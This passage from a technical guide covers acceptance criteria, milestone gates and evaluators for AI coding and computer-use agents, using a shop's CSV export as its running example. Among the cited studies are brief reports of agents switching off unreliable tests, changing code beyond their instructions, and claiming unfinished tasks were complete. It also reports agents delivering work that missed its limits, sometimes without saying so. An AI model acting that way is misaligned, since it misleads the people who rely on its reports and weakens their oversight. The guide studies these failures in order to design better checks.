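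The researchers then used subgoals to train a much smaller model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. Ordinary training by trial and error rewards a web agent only if the whole task succeeds, so the agent learns little from a run that almost worked. They trained a second model to estimate progress, P, between 0 and 1, and added a reward for any step that increased it:

new reward = r + α × (P after the step − P before the step)

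Here r is the reward for completing the task, and α sets how much progress counts. Gemma's success rate rose from 6.4% to 43.0%. Training on examples of successful runs had already brought it to 30.9%, and the full method without the progress reward levelled off at about 35%, so the subgoals account for roughly eight percentage points of the increase.

The most useful result for gates is Wang and colleagues' test of how well the subgoals predicted success. Agents that completed every subgoal also completed the task 79% of the time. But only 60% of successful runs had completed every subgoal, because some agents found another valid route. A gate that required every subgoal would have rejected the other 40% of successful runs.

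The subgoals worked better as a measure of progress. The researchers scored each run by the share of subgoals it completed. A randomly chosen successful run outscored a randomly chosen failed one 84% of the time, counting ties as half. This suggests that a milestone should specify a result the task needs and let the agent choose how to reach it. The shop needs a complete file for 100,000 orders, but a milestone that requires the server to send it in batches of 1,000 could fail a good solution that sends it another way.

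With subgoals, agents got stuck less often but stopped at the wrong place more often. Gemini did so in 12.0% of runs, up from 9.5%. Wang and colleagues explain that the agent now reached final pages it had never reached before. Reducing stalls can therefore increase false completions, which makes the last check more important.

### How a division goes wrong

A long list written at the start can commit a project to untested decisions. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the first session of Anthropic's feature-list harness could write down hundreds of features and so force later sessions to carry out mistaken design choices. The rule that protects the list makes this worse, because agents that may change only the "passes" field have no approved way to correct a bad entry.

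In a later harness, Anthropic kept the opening plan at a high level, out of concern that one wrong technical detail would spread through everything built on it. The plan turned a one-sentence request for a game maker into 16 features across ten stages, called sprints, and the agents settled the details of each sprint just before starting it. Anthropic dropped the sprints when a stronger model arrived. No published experiment isolates the effect of leaving out detail, but the reasoning also applies to the shop, which can safely decide at the start that large accounts must work but has less reason to decide then how the server will assemble the file.

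Parts can also pass their own checks but fail to work together. Raph's *828 Tests Passed. The Feature Didn't Work* describes such a case from SAM, an open-source platform where users type a task and a coding agent carries it out. Agents built a new version of this feature in eight pieces, each with a clear scope, acceptance criteria and tests. An automated reviewer examined every piece, and all 828 user interface tests passed.

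In the first real trial, the platform prepared a machine, created a workspace and marked the task as running, but nothing else happened. About half an hour later, Raph opened the workspace and found the coding agent waiting for its first instruction. The software had recorded a session for the agent, but the agent would start only if someone connected through a browser, which the feature was meant to make unnecessary.

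Several of the eight pieces handled the user's instruction, but each was built on the assumption that another would deliver it. One created the session and left the rest to the machine. Another saved the instruction for display, on the assumption that the agent received it elsewhere. The specification was written as if the old version worked, but the old version had the same gap. The repair took about 629 lines of code. The project now requires every feature to have at least one test of the complete path from user input to output.

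Raph concedes that this is basic integration testing, and a single case cannot show how common the problem is. He argues that agents make the problem more likely because they build what is in the specification and do not ask about the gaps. The slices for the CSV download reduce the danger because the first one already connects the database to the server, but they leave the connection to the page until last. The test at the fourth gate should therefore click the button as a customer with 100,000 orders, then count the rows in the file.

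Later work can damage earlier work even when the task is divided sensibly. Agents in the study by Deng and colleagues received coherent milestones in a workable order and built each one on their own previous code. Frontier models that scored over 80% on isolated tasks reached at most 38% in this setting. The strongest of the 12 models was Claude Opus 4.6, so newer ones may do better. The agents kept adding new functions at a steady rate but increasingly failed to keep the old ones working. Early bugs spread to the milestones that depended on the faulty code until progress stalled.

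A gate has to repeat earlier checks as well as run its own. If the shop's agent changes the server to fetch 100,000 orders in batches, it could apply the customer filter to the first batch and forget it for the rest. The file would then have the right number of rows but include other customers' orders.

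## How acceptance criteria are written

A milestone gate has to check more than the number of rows to catch another customer's orders in a large export. Someone has to write that additional check into the acceptance criteria before the agent starts the milestone.

### What a criterion contains

A checkable criterion describes an observable state, names the evidence for it, sets a pass/fail threshold, and lists what must not get worse.

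*JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 2,596 criteria for 100 web applications that coding agents had to build. Each criterion includes the conditions to set up, the actions to take, the expected result and the kinds of evidence that count. For most claims about behaviour, the evaluator has to run the application, because reading the code is not enough. For the shop's access rule, the setup is two customers with orders, one of them logged in. The action is a request for the other customer's file, the expected result is an error response containing no orders, and the evidence is the server's reply.

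Agents often deliver poor work when nobody has told them the acceptance threshold. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (Frochte and Schmidt, 2026), agents had to build simulations of devices, such as a motor with a flywheel, that matched recorded measurements. The agents were told how much random noise the measurements contained but not how close the match had to be. Nine language models reached the required accuracy at least once. They also had 58 failed runs, and in 39 of those the simulation missed the limit even on the data the agent had used to tune it. In 23 of those 39, the agent mentioned a shortfall in its report but delivered the simulation anyway.

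The researchers then repeated three combinations of model and task that had often failed in this way. With the original wording, none of 9 runs succeeded. When the task stated that the error could be at most √2 (about 1.4) times the noise, 5 of 11 runs succeeded. When the instructions also required the agent to compare its error with this limit and either repair the simulation or report the shortfall, 8 of 13 runs succeeded. The gain would probably be smaller for models that already succeed without a stated limit.

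The list of what must not get worse matters because agents break things that used to work. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models tasks that grew in stages and kept testing the earlier requirements. Of the requirements that had already passed, 11.4% failed a later check. For each group of requirements, the benchmark's specification also lists the existing behaviour the agent must preserve. For the CSV download, such a list would include the existing order page and the shop's set of outside libraries.

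### From a weak criterion to a strong one

Suppose the agent proposes "Large exports finish within 60 seconds" as the criterion for the third milestone. An agent could take "large" to mean 500 orders. Even if "large" meant 100,000 orders, a server that produced an empty file in two seconds would pass.

A stronger version is: "The export of a seeded account with 100,000 orders has 100,001 lines, finishes within 60 seconds, and contains only that account's orders." A seeded account is a test account that a script fills with known data, so anyone can recreate it and knows what the file should contain. The extra line is for the column headings. To test the last condition, the script also has to create orders for a second account, because otherwise there would be no other orders for the export to include by mistake.

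This criterion still has gaps. If the server fetches orders in batches and two batches overlap, the file might repeat one order and omit another but still have the right number of lines, so the check should compare the order numbers with those in the database. A delivery note that contains a line break would add a line to a correct file, so the check should count orders with a CSV parser. The result also depends on the machine, so the criterion should name which one to use.

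The shop asked only that the download work for such accounts, so the 60-second limit is a new decision. A person at the shop should confirm it, or the agent may build an expensive solution to meet a limit nobody needed, as TRW nearly did with its one-second response time.

### A command and its expected output

The most direct criterion is a command and its expected output. For the shop, it might be "Run `check_export.py` on the seeded account and expect `100000 orders, 0 missing, 0 from other customers`." OpenAI uses this form in its execution plans and wants acceptance to be behaviour a person can verify. One of its examples is a web page that returns a success code and the text "OK" once the server is running. Its example of what to avoid is "Added a HealthCheck struct", which only describes a piece of code.

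OpenAI also suggests tests that fail before the change and pass afterwards. Running a test before the change exposes one that would pass whatever the agent did, for example because it never opens the file. In Feng and colleagues' benchmark, every new check had to fail on the previous stage of a reference solution and pass on the next. They also tried some checks on deliberately faulty programs. The shop can do the same by removing the customer filter from a copy of the code and confirming that the script reports a failure.

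Commands suit anything a program can measure, such as counts, speeds and whether the software builds. They also suit projects that replace an old system, because both versions can process the same data and a command can compare the outputs. For such projects, OpenAI's *code modernization* guide calls for a file that defines what "matching outputs" means. Without that definition, it is unclear whether the same orders in a different sequence count as a match. A command is a poor way to judge whether an error message is clear, and it is useless if the evaluator cannot run it.

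### Sentence patterns

Requirements written in ordinary prose often leave out when they apply. In *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)* (2009), Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues at the aircraft engine maker Rolls-Royce proposed five sentence patterns to fix this. They developed the patterns while rewriting safety rules for engine controllers. Kiro's "when X happens, the system shall do Y" follows one of the five.

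| Pattern | When it applies | In the CSV example |
|---|---|---|
| The system shall … | Always | The export shall contain only the logged-in customer's orders |
| When … | After an event | When a customer requests their order history, the shop shall return a file with every order they have placed |
| While … | During a state | While an export is running, the order page shall load within two seconds |
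| If … then … | After something unwanted | If a request names another customer's account, then the shop shall return an error and no orders |
| Where … | Only if the system has a certain feature | Where the shop sells gift cards, the export shall include gift card orders |

The "if" pattern has its own keyword because, in the engineers' experience, early requirements often leave out what should happen when something goes wrong. A writer who has to fill in all five patterns is more likely to think of the forbidden request.

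The engineers tried the patterns on 36 requirements from a regulation. They ended up with 47, averaging 26 words instead of 37, and counted fewer faults of each of the eight kinds they looked for. The sample was small, and Mavin and colleagues warn that the exercise could not show whether other requirements were still missing. The patterns also do not supply thresholds. One rewritten requirement still forbids "unacceptable thrust or power oscillations" without a limit that defines what is unacceptable.

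The encyclopedia article *Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax* adds that sentences with more than three preconditions become unwieldy, and that formulas or tables express some rules better. The patterns are also poorly suited to constraints on how a system is built. For the ban on new dependencies, comparing two lists of libraries is simpler.

Given/When/Then is a related format that describes one concrete example at a time:

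```
Given Ana has 3 orders and Ben has 2
When Ana downloads her order history
Then the file contains Ana's 3 orders
And the file contains none of Ben's orders
```

As Piskala explains, tools such as Cucumber can run these scenarios as automated tests, and people who don't program can still read them. The format is therefore useful when the shop's manager and its developers need to agree on what a customer should experience. But a scenario covers only its own example, so one with three orders doesn't test what happens with 100,000. A programmer or agent also has to write the code behind each line, and that code may check less than the line describes. For example, a test that only counted three rows would pass even if one of them were Ben's.

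### Feature records and general properties

Anthropic's feature list uses a record with a description, test steps and a pass mark. An entry for the shop's last milestone might look like this:

```
{
  "description": "Customer downloads their order history",
  "steps": [
    "Log in as the test customer with 10 orders",
    "Open the orders page and click Download",
    "Open the file in a spreadsheet program",
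    "Confirm that it lists the same 10 orders as the page"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

Records like this work well for software with many visible features, because every unfinished feature stays on the list. They work less well for speed or security, because a single true-or-false field does not show how close the export came to its time limit, and no short series of clicks can prove that the shop never leaks an order.

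For criteria that use "never" or "always", the shop can state a property that must hold for all inputs: for every customer, the file contains each of that customer's orders exactly once and nothing else. A property-based testing tool then generates many accounts and looks for one that breaks the property. It might try a customer with no orders, or a product name with commas and quotation marks. Piskala recommends such tests for agents because a model can write different code each time from the same specification, while the property stays the same.

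Checking a property can also catch errors that comparing outputs would miss. One agent in Frochte and Schmidt's study built a model of a battery-driven motor that matched every measurement, including those from five experiments it had never seen. But the simulated motor took in 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy, which is impossible. A check that energy in equals energy out exposed the fault, and none of the other 67 models failed it. The researchers had added this check only after a delivery made them suspicious, so someone still has to think of the right property.

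Properties suit calculations, data conversion and access rules. They do not help with appearance, and a tool can try only some of the possible inputs. A property can also be too weak. An empty file satisfies "never show another customer's orders", so the shop's version also requires the file to include all of the customer's own orders.

### Rubrics for design, research and writing

When work has no single correct output, a rubric can break its quality into items that are scored separately. Anthropic's harness for building whole applications used an evaluator to score product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. The work failed if any score fell below the minimum for that item.

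Minimums matter because an average can hide a serious fault. If the CSV export scores 10 out of 10 for speed, layout and clear error messages but 0 for privacy, its average is still 7.5. Qiao and colleagues measured this effect by marking some criteria as mandatory and accepting an application only if all its core tasks passed. Across five models, the average task score was 87.7%, but only 51.5% of the applications were acceptable. One financial dashboard scored 90% even though it silently turned a negative transfer into a positive one.

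The wording of a rubric also influences the work if the builder can read it. Anthropic gave its design criteria to both the builder and the evaluator, and found that the phrase "museum quality" made the designs look more alike. The company showed the evaluator examples with detailed scores so that its judgments would match a person's preferences and vary less from round to round.

Rubrics for research need to specify evidence. In *Outcomes*, a guide for Anthropic's agent platform, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) had an agent write a short brief on the costs of electric car charging stations. One topic was demand charges, the fees that electricity companies base on peak use. If a rubric only requires the brief to cover demand charges, the evaluator can approve it for having a paragraph on them. The guide's rubric required a price per kilowatt or a share of operating costs. For a charging company's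 profit or loss, it required the company's latest annual or quarterly report as the source and ruled out press releases.

The evaluator rejected the first draft on both points. It rejected the second because the agent had cited a press release the company had filed with the US financial regulator. It accepted the third, which still had two faults. The quotation meant to prove the company's loss was a table heading that did not give the amount. The loss figure also came from the 2024 annual report, although the run took place in May 2026 and newer reports should have been available. The rubric covered both faults, so even a precise rubric works only if the evaluator applies all of it.

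Anthropic's *Define outcomes* suggests giving the model an example of work known to be good, asking what makes it good, and turning the answer into criteria. It also warns that vague criteria lead to inconsistent verdicts, yet its sample rubric for a financial model asks for growth assumptions that are "explicitly stated and reasonable". An evaluator can check whether the assumptions are stated, but the rubric gives it no way to decide whether they are reasonable.

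When experts disagree, a rubric should not reward one side's answer. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on software design proposals, bases its yes/no criteria on expert discussions. If the experts identified a problem but never agreed on a solution, the agent can earn credit for noticing the problem but not for proposing a particular fix. Rubrics remain weakest for judging whether an argument is original or an essay is worth reading, and a person may need to judge those qualities directly.

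### OpenAI's six elements of a goal

Criteria describe the result, but an agent working alone also needs limits on what it may change and a rule for when to give up. OpenAI's guide to goals in Codex, which are objectives the agent pursues over many turns, recommends defining six things. The last column applies them to the CSV download.

| Element | What it defines | In the CSV example |
|---|---|---|
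| Outcome | What should be true at the end | Customers can download every order they have placed |
| Verification surface | The test, report or other evidence that proves it | The export script, run on accounts with 0, 10 and 100,000 orders |
| Constraints | What must not get worse | No new dependency, no access to other customers' orders, all existing tests still pass |
| Boundaries | The files, tools and data the agent may use | The order page, the export code and the test database, but no real customer data |
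| Iteration policy | How the agent chooses its next attempt | Record each change and its result, then investigate the likeliest cause of the failure |
| Blocked stop condition | When to stop and report | If the test database is unavailable or no promising approach remains, list the attempts and what is needed to continue |

In OpenAI's main example, the agent must bring the response time of a shop's checkout below 120 milliseconds for 95% of requests, while all correctness tests pass. An improvement from 180 to 135 milliseconds does not complete the goal, and neither does a faster checkout that fails its tests. If the agent cannot run the speed test, it must report the problem and may not declare success.

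In research tasks, the desired result may be impossible to achieve. OpenAI describes an attempt to reproduce *Deep Hedging*, a paper on using neural networks to manage financial risk. The available materials lacked the original training data and random settings, so the agent could not repeat the experiments exactly. Asking it simply to reproduce the paper would have forced it to fail or exaggerate, so the goal was the strongest reproduction the evidence allowed, with a report that separated confirmed, approximate and blocked results.

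OpenAI advises against using a goal for small edits or when nobody can define what counts as finished. It supports the six elements with examples but no measurements, so it is unclear how much each one contributes.

### When to write the criteria

If the team fixes every criterion at the start, a person can review them all at once, and the agent cannot lower the standard when the work becomes difficult. But people then have to decide details before they have seen anything work. Feng and colleagues looked at 147 groups of requirements that came up after the first stage of a task, and judged that 85 of them depended on information from the user, or on a discovery, that was not available earlier.

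In their main experiment, models completed 40.3% of the tasks when they received all the requirements at once, 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages, and 64.1% when they also received reports of failures. The researchers had written the final requirements and checks in advance for all three conditions, and the staged runs gave the models more turns. The results support giving an agent one part at a time more than they support writing the criteria late.

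The shop can combine the two approaches by fixing its three conditions at the start and leaving the wording of error messages until the last milestone. Later criteria may add detail but must not weaken the original conditions. Choi's separate files for the target and the plan allow a similar split.

### The sprint contract

In Anthropic's later harness, where the specification stayed high-level, two agents had to agree before each sprint on what "done" meant. Anthropic called the result a sprint contract. The procedure had five steps:

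1. The builder, the agent that writes the code, proposes what it will build and how to verify it. It puts the proposal in a file.
2. The evaluator reads the file and considers whether this is the right thing to build. It replies in the same file or a new one.
3. The builder revises the proposal, and the two continue until they agree. The builder writes no code before then.
4. The builder does the work, reviews it and hands it over.
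5. The evaluator tries the running application and tests it against the contract.

The contracts could be very detailed. For the game maker, the contract for a single sprint had 27 criteria for the level editor.

For the shop's second milestone, the builder might propose that a request without a login must return an error. The evaluator could object that this ignores a customer who logs in normally and then changes the account number in the web address. The builder adds that case. The evaluator might then point out that an error page could still contain order data, so the final criterion becomes "an error and no orders".

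Some evidence suggests that it helps to have the builder explain its understanding first. *SWE-Clar* (2026) asked agents about 512 client requirements and also tested the code they wrote. Depending on the model, the code passed 86% to 91% of the time when the agent had answered correctly, but only 34% to 68% of the time when it had answered incorrectly. Difficult requirements may cause both the wrong answers and the bad code, but a wrong answer is still a useful warning before the work starts.

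Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Agent Interaction in Practice*, describe a more tightly defined version in a system called buddyMe. Here the builder's document contains a summary, a list of deliverables, measurable success criteria, a technical approach, known risks and a plan. The evaluator considers four questions:

- Do the deliverables cover everything the user needs, including what the user only implied?
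- Can someone verify the success criteria?
- Does the plan cover every deliverable?
- Does the document recognise what could go wrong?

The evaluator then gives a score between 0 and 1, and 0.8 is enough to proceed. The developers chose a score over a yes-or-no decision because models often gave 0.8 and still answered "not approved". They considered the score more reliable, although the refusal could equally have been the more reliable signal. After three rounds without agreement, buddyMe adopts the builder's latest version. This keeps a travel guide, one of the system's test tasks, from stalling, but for a disagreement about customer privacy, the shop would do better to stop and ask a person.

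Two agents can also agree on a contract that the requester would not accept. If both misread the request in the same way, their contract can precisely specify the wrong file.

### Common faults

Most faulty criteria are easy to repair once someone notices them.

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective wording | "The file is well formatted" | "The file opens in a spreadsheet program with one order per row and the agreed columns" |
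| A check nobody can run | "The export works for our largest customer", when the agent has no access to real accounts | Use a seeded account of the same size |
| A requirement with no criterion | No check covers the ban on new dependencies | Compare the library lists at every gate |
| A criterion that dictates the method | "The server sends orders in batches of 1,000" | "The file is complete and finishes within 60 seconds" |

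A missing criterion is the hardest fault to see, because every check that exists can still pass. One remedy is to go through the specification sentence by sentence and write a matching criterion beside each. Requirements that go beyond working features need particular attention. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark that compares coding agents with senior engineers, more than half of the criteria an agent must meet to pass concern something other than whether the code works correctly. An agent can fail for not mentioning a risk or for overstating a result.

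A criterion can also measure the wrong thing precisely. Frochte and Schmidt had agents model a real magnetic switch and judged the results by nine features, such as how quickly the switch closed. Of 35 runs, 14 passed on all nine. For comparison, they also applied a limit on the total difference between simulated and measured curves. Only one run met it, mainly because tiny shifts in timing produced large differences. The engineer who had built the device tended to give higher ratings to models that missed fewer features. The feature list was still too lenient, since it accepted five of the seven runs the engineer had rated "not good".

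Criteria that dictate the method can reject good work or let bad work through. Nowicki and Bhat warn that if a rubric prescribes a specific command and that command is unavailable, the check may never run and nobody may notice. They recommend defining what counts as proof and letting the evaluator decide how to get it. Some restrictions on method are still legitimate. The shop asked for no new dependencies, so the criteria should include that rule, but they should not include a batch size that the agent chose for its own plan.

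## How the check at a gate is run

An evaluator with good criteria can still reach a wrong verdict by applying them to the wrong evidence. Suppose the shop's agent runs the export script, gets a clean result, and then breaks the customer filter while tidying the code. Its report that the script passed is true only of the earlier version. A gate needs a fixed order of steps so that the verdict applies to the current version of the work.

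### The steps

1. **Freeze the state.** The harness waits for background jobs to finish, then saves a copy of the code and data.
2. **Collect evidence.** The evaluator runs commands, opens files or uses the application on that copy. It covers the criteria of this milestone and of all earlier ones.
3. **Judge each criterion.** The evaluator marks it met, unmet or unknown, and records the evidence.
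4. **Continue** if every criterion is met. The saved copy becomes a state to return to if later work goes wrong.
5. **Repair** if any criterion is unmet. The agent receives the failed criterion with the evidence and changes the work, and the gate starts again from step 1.
6. **Hand over to a person** if the agent has used up its attempts, if something outside its control blocks it, or if a criterion remains unknown.

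The harness should carry out the last three steps, because an agent might otherwise carry on after a failed check.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the early steps of a check for agents that operate phones and desktop computers. In the Android tests, the researchers saved a snapshot of the phone when the agent stopped, so that every check could start from the same state. The checker could only use commands that read data, so it could not alter what it was checking. It marked a requirement as met only if it had observed the result directly, for example by reading a saved file. A message from the agent that it had saved the file could suggest where to look but did not count as proof. To mark a requirement as unmet, the checker needed two separate observations. If it had too little evidence either way, it left the requirement undecided.

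A model that also writes the criteria should do so before it sees the work. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model that wrote and scored a rubric in one step fitted the criteria to what the agent had done. Models also added requirements the task never stated, which can make a gate reject finished work.

Whether to repair the work or hand it over depends on why the check failed. Rosset and colleagues separate avoidable mistakes, such as choosing the wrong product, from obstacles, such as a login page for which the agent has no password. Trying again might fix a mistake, but it will not get the agent past the login page. For the remaining cases, a cap limits the number of rounds, which several of the systems below set at three.

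### What different evaluators can examine

Evaluators differ mainly in the evidence available to them.

| Evaluator | Evidence it works from | What it could miss in the CSV example |
|---|---|---|
| A script | The measurements its author chose | A confusing error message, if nobody wrote a check for it |
| The working agent | Everything in its context, including its own explanations | Its own misreading of "full order history" |
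| A model that reads the transcript | The agent's messages and the command output they include | A change to the code after the last test |
| A grader with a separate context | The finished work and a rubric | A fault that the rubric does not mention |
| A checker with access to the machine | Saved files, databases and settings | A wrong value that it works out in the same wrong way |

#### Scripts, and a judge to supplement them

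Spotify uses agents to change code across thousands of software components. Its *Background Coding Agents* describes a set of scripts that format, build and test each change. The harness chooses the scripts based on the files in the component, and the agent only has to call one general "verify" tool. The tool returns a short success message or the most relevant errors, which keeps long build logs from filling the context window. The harness runs the scripts again before the agent can submit its change for review, and blocks the submission if any of them fails.

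Code can build and pass its tests without matching the request. Some of Spotify's agents reorganised code unprompted or switched off unreliable tests, so the company added a model as a judge to compare the lines the agent changed with the original request. Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The agent then corrected itself about half the time, which leaves roughly one session in eight without a successful correction. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge itself, so some vetoes may have rejected good changes, and the number of bad changes it approved is unknown.

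#### The agent that did the work

In Codex, the agent that does the work also checks it. OpenAI prompts Codex to compare the objective with concrete evidence, such as changed files and test results, before it marks a goal complete. Codex can start a goal and mark it complete, but only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear it. If the budget runs out, Codex has to stop, summarise its progress and name the next useful step. The goal remains incomplete.

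In this audit, the agent can repeat the mistakes it made in the work, and it may also stop checking too soon. Li and colleagues describe a database task on which Kimi K2.7 Code judged the task finished and stopped with a score of 0.92, just short of passing the hidden checks.

#### A model that reads the transcript

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a goal command that uses a second model to check whether a condition has been met. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model after each turn. The model returns a verdict of met, not yet met or impossible, with a short reason. If the condition is not yet met, Claude starts another turn with that reason as guidance. Claude Code postpones the check while background work is running and stops the loop if Claude goes several turns without using a tool.

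The evaluator cannot run commands or open files. Anthropic therefore advises users to write conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate, such as a test command that finishes without errors. The shop's condition should require the agent to run the export script and show the result. To check the work without relying on the transcript, the shop can use a "Stop hook", which can run a script whenever Claude finishes a turn.

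Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, measured how well a similar evaluator works. Six models handled simulated customer-service requests for a shop, such as returns and changes to orders. A second call to the same model read at most the last eight messages, with no access to the shop's database. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 correct ones, for less than one cent per case. But it ran only after the agent had finished, when a rejection could not reverse a refund or cancellation, so a gate for such actions has to come before them.

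Models that judge other agents' work also tend to be lenient. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) examined models that judged about 1,300 recorded runs on websites and desktop computers, and found that some caught only half of the failures and that their reasoning often explained away the agent's mistakes. Rosset and colleagues measured false-pass rates of at least 45% and 22% for two earlier judges of web agents. Their own verifier, which looks for the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, reduced the rate to 1–8%.

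#### A grader with its own context

Outcomes, a feature of Anthropic's agent platform, gives the rubric and the finished work to a grader with a separate context window, so that the agent's choices do not influence it. The grader explains which criteria failed, and the agent revises the work. The cap is three rounds by default and can be raised to 20. A session that reaches the cap ends with a specific status, which the shop's harness should treat as a handover. Another status marks a rubric that does not fit the task, for example one that contradicts the task description.

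Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that agents using Outcomes succeeded up to 10 points more often than agents in an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. Success improved by 8.4% on Word documents and 10.1% on PowerPoint files. These are internal results, and the announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or a comparison with an agent that had the same number of attempts but no grader. A grader with a separate context can also miss faults. The brief on electric car charging passed with two faults that its rubric covered.

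#### A checker that explores

Sun and colleagues compared three kinds of evaluator on the same tasks. A model that judged screenshots wrongly passed 15% to 28% of failed runs, depending on the environment. Scripts that a model had written for each task wrongly passed 17% to 26%. The third evaluator, VeriCUA, wrongly passed 5% to 14%. It inspects the application before writing its requirements, then chooses further checks based on what it finds. The scripts did badly on scientific software because the model wrote them without checking where the programs stored their data.

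VeriCUA returned no verdict on 18% to 30% of runs. Sun and colleagues counted these as rejections, which partly explains VeriCUA's low false-pass rate. Rejecting uncertain runs to avoid false passes may be reasonable for the shop's customer privacy checks, where a person can review those runs, but it would be less reasonable for checking the wording of a button.

### StateAct: a gate that never reads the agent's account

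*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues at Salesforce, 2026) went further in separating the evaluator from the agent. Its agent does desktop tasks mostly by reading and changing files and application data directly. When the agent declares itself finished, a gate checks the result using only the exact text of the task and access to the machine. The gate doesn't receive the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping, and it cannot edit files.

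The gate has to find the finished work on its own, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent made. In one task, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A file in the downloads folder listed all 14, but the calendar contained only eight, so the gate sent the agent back. The gate can send the agent back up to three times.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on the 108 long tasks of OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop work, with Claude Opus 4.8. They then removed one part at a time:

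| Version | Tasks fully completed | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| Without the gate | 23.1% | 57.5% |
| Without compaction and the written plan | 21.3% | 58.7% |
| Working through the screen instead of files and data | 18.5% | 51.3% |

The gate raised the number of completed tasks from 25 to 29, though chance may have contributed to so small a difference. The gate sent back 28 tasks, six of which ended in full success.

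The gate was much worse at judging whether tasks were complete. Of the 105 tasks that reached it, 29 were truly complete, and it passed 28 of them. It also passed 68 of the 76 flawed ones. The gate was good at finding work that was missing, unsaved or in the wrong place, but it had no answer key. When it worked out a value from the same source and with the same interpretation as the agent, it reached the same wrong answer.

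The researchers examined all 79 imperfect tasks, including three that never reached the gate. The main cause in 38 was faulty reasoning by the agent, such as a wrong value or a misread instruction. In 14, the gate accepted a fault it should have been able to detect. Another 22 involved ambiguous instructions or abilities the agent lacked, such as working with audio or video, and five remained unclassified.

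A check that doesn't rely on the agent's report can still repeat the agent's mistakes. If the shop's gate applies the same wrong reading of "full order history" as the agent, it will approve a file with years of orders missing. A script that checks for exactly 100,000 orders from the seeded account would reject the file, because someone set that number before the agent interpreted the request.

### StructAgent: milestone checks and a final audit

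StateAct checks only the end of the task. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that also checks milestones along the way. At the start, a model turns the request into a short list of outcomes, each marked as pending. After each step, a verifier examines recent screenshots, the text of the interface and the agent's latest actions. If the answer is not on the screen, the verifier can request one read-only check, such as searching a file or reading spreadsheet cells.

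A clear result from that check overrides the verifier's assessment of the screen, but the assessment stands if the check is inconclusive. Only the verifier can mark an outcome as achieved, and it can withdraw that status if later evidence contradicts it. When progress stalls, the harness responds according to the cause, with measures such as a new plan, a repair to the environment or a handover to a person.

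Once the agent claims the whole task is done and the verifier has approved every outcome, a final auditor tries to refute the claim. It receives the task text, screenshots and accepted evidence but none of the agent's reasoning. If the list of outcomes conflicts with the task text, the auditor follows the text, because a model wrote the list and may have left something out.

In one test, an agent had to enter the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet. It claimed to be finished after entering eight. The auditor rejected the claim, and the agent completed all 21. The same model without the harness left 19 cells blank and pasted a search query into another.

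Wu and colleagues also tested the verifier on 354 complete runs. A version that used only screenshots recognised 67% of the successful runs, and one that also used file and application checks recognised 81%. The reported scores imply that about seven in ten of the runs each version accepted were complete, so the additional checks mainly reduced false fails. They also reviewed 100 disagreements between the two versions at intermediate steps. The version with additional checks was right in 63, the screenshot version was right in 31, and six were unclear. The additional checks went wrong when their information was out of date or they measured something only loosely related to the requirement.

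Qwen3.5-27B's success rate on a set of desktop tasks rose from 31.6% to 62.2% with the full harness. The harness also added planning, memory and tools, so the gates may account for only part of the gain. The researchers audited 83 failed runs and attributed 30% of them mainly to the verifier, which accepted weak evidence, missed finished work, or failed to detect that later actions had undone earlier progress.

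### When the harness refuses to end the run

A gate can block a false completion without getting the work finished. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, studied this with tasks that require a fixed number of items, such as finding 50 matching files in a software project. They compared three versions of the controller, the part of the harness that carries out the agent's actions:

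- The **standard** controller let the agent stop whenever it chose.
- The **gated** controller refused to end the run until a verifier had accepted enough items.
- The **tracking** controller also refused to end the run, but it recorded progress, filtered out duplicates and directed the agent to unfinished work.

The table gives success rates for two ways of building the agent around each model. "Finding files" covers 36 tasks. "Small repairs" covers 24 lists of small data checks and corrections. Each item on a list has its own automatic check.

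| Task and model | Standard | Gated | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files, GPT-4.1 mini | 3% and 8% | 8% and 3% | 72% and 72% |
| Finding files, GPT-4.1 | 31% and 31% | 33% and 39% | 72% and 72% |
| Finding files, GPT-5.4 | 31% and 17% | 47% and 22% | 69% and 78% |
| Small repairs, GPT-4.1 mini | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% | 50% and 50% |
| Small repairs, GPT-4.1 | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% | 29% and 29% |
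| Small repairs, GPT-5.4 | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% | 25% and 25% |

On the small repairs, agents with the gate used up their budgets instead of stopping early. One of the GPT-5.4 agents stopped early in 46% of its runs with the standard controller. With the gate it never stopped early, but every run used up its budget without completing the task. False claims of completion were rare even without a gate. On these repairs, the standard agents in the table made none, and an agent with added memory made them in 17% of runs with two of the three models. In most early stops, the agent asked for help or gave a final answer that did not claim success.

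The tracking controller's results overstate the effect of information alone, because the controller corrected some of the agent's actions itself. It could, for example, replace a repeated search with a search of the next page. The controller also needs a verifier that responds during the run. Even so, the contrast shows that an agent needs to know which work remains. For the shop's agent, the message "Orders 50,001 to 60,000 are missing" is more useful than "not complete".

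Commercial coding agents also did worse when tasks required more files. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 each solved seven of nine tasks that required 50 files, but only three of nine that required 100. Telling them to keep a checklist did not change these counts.

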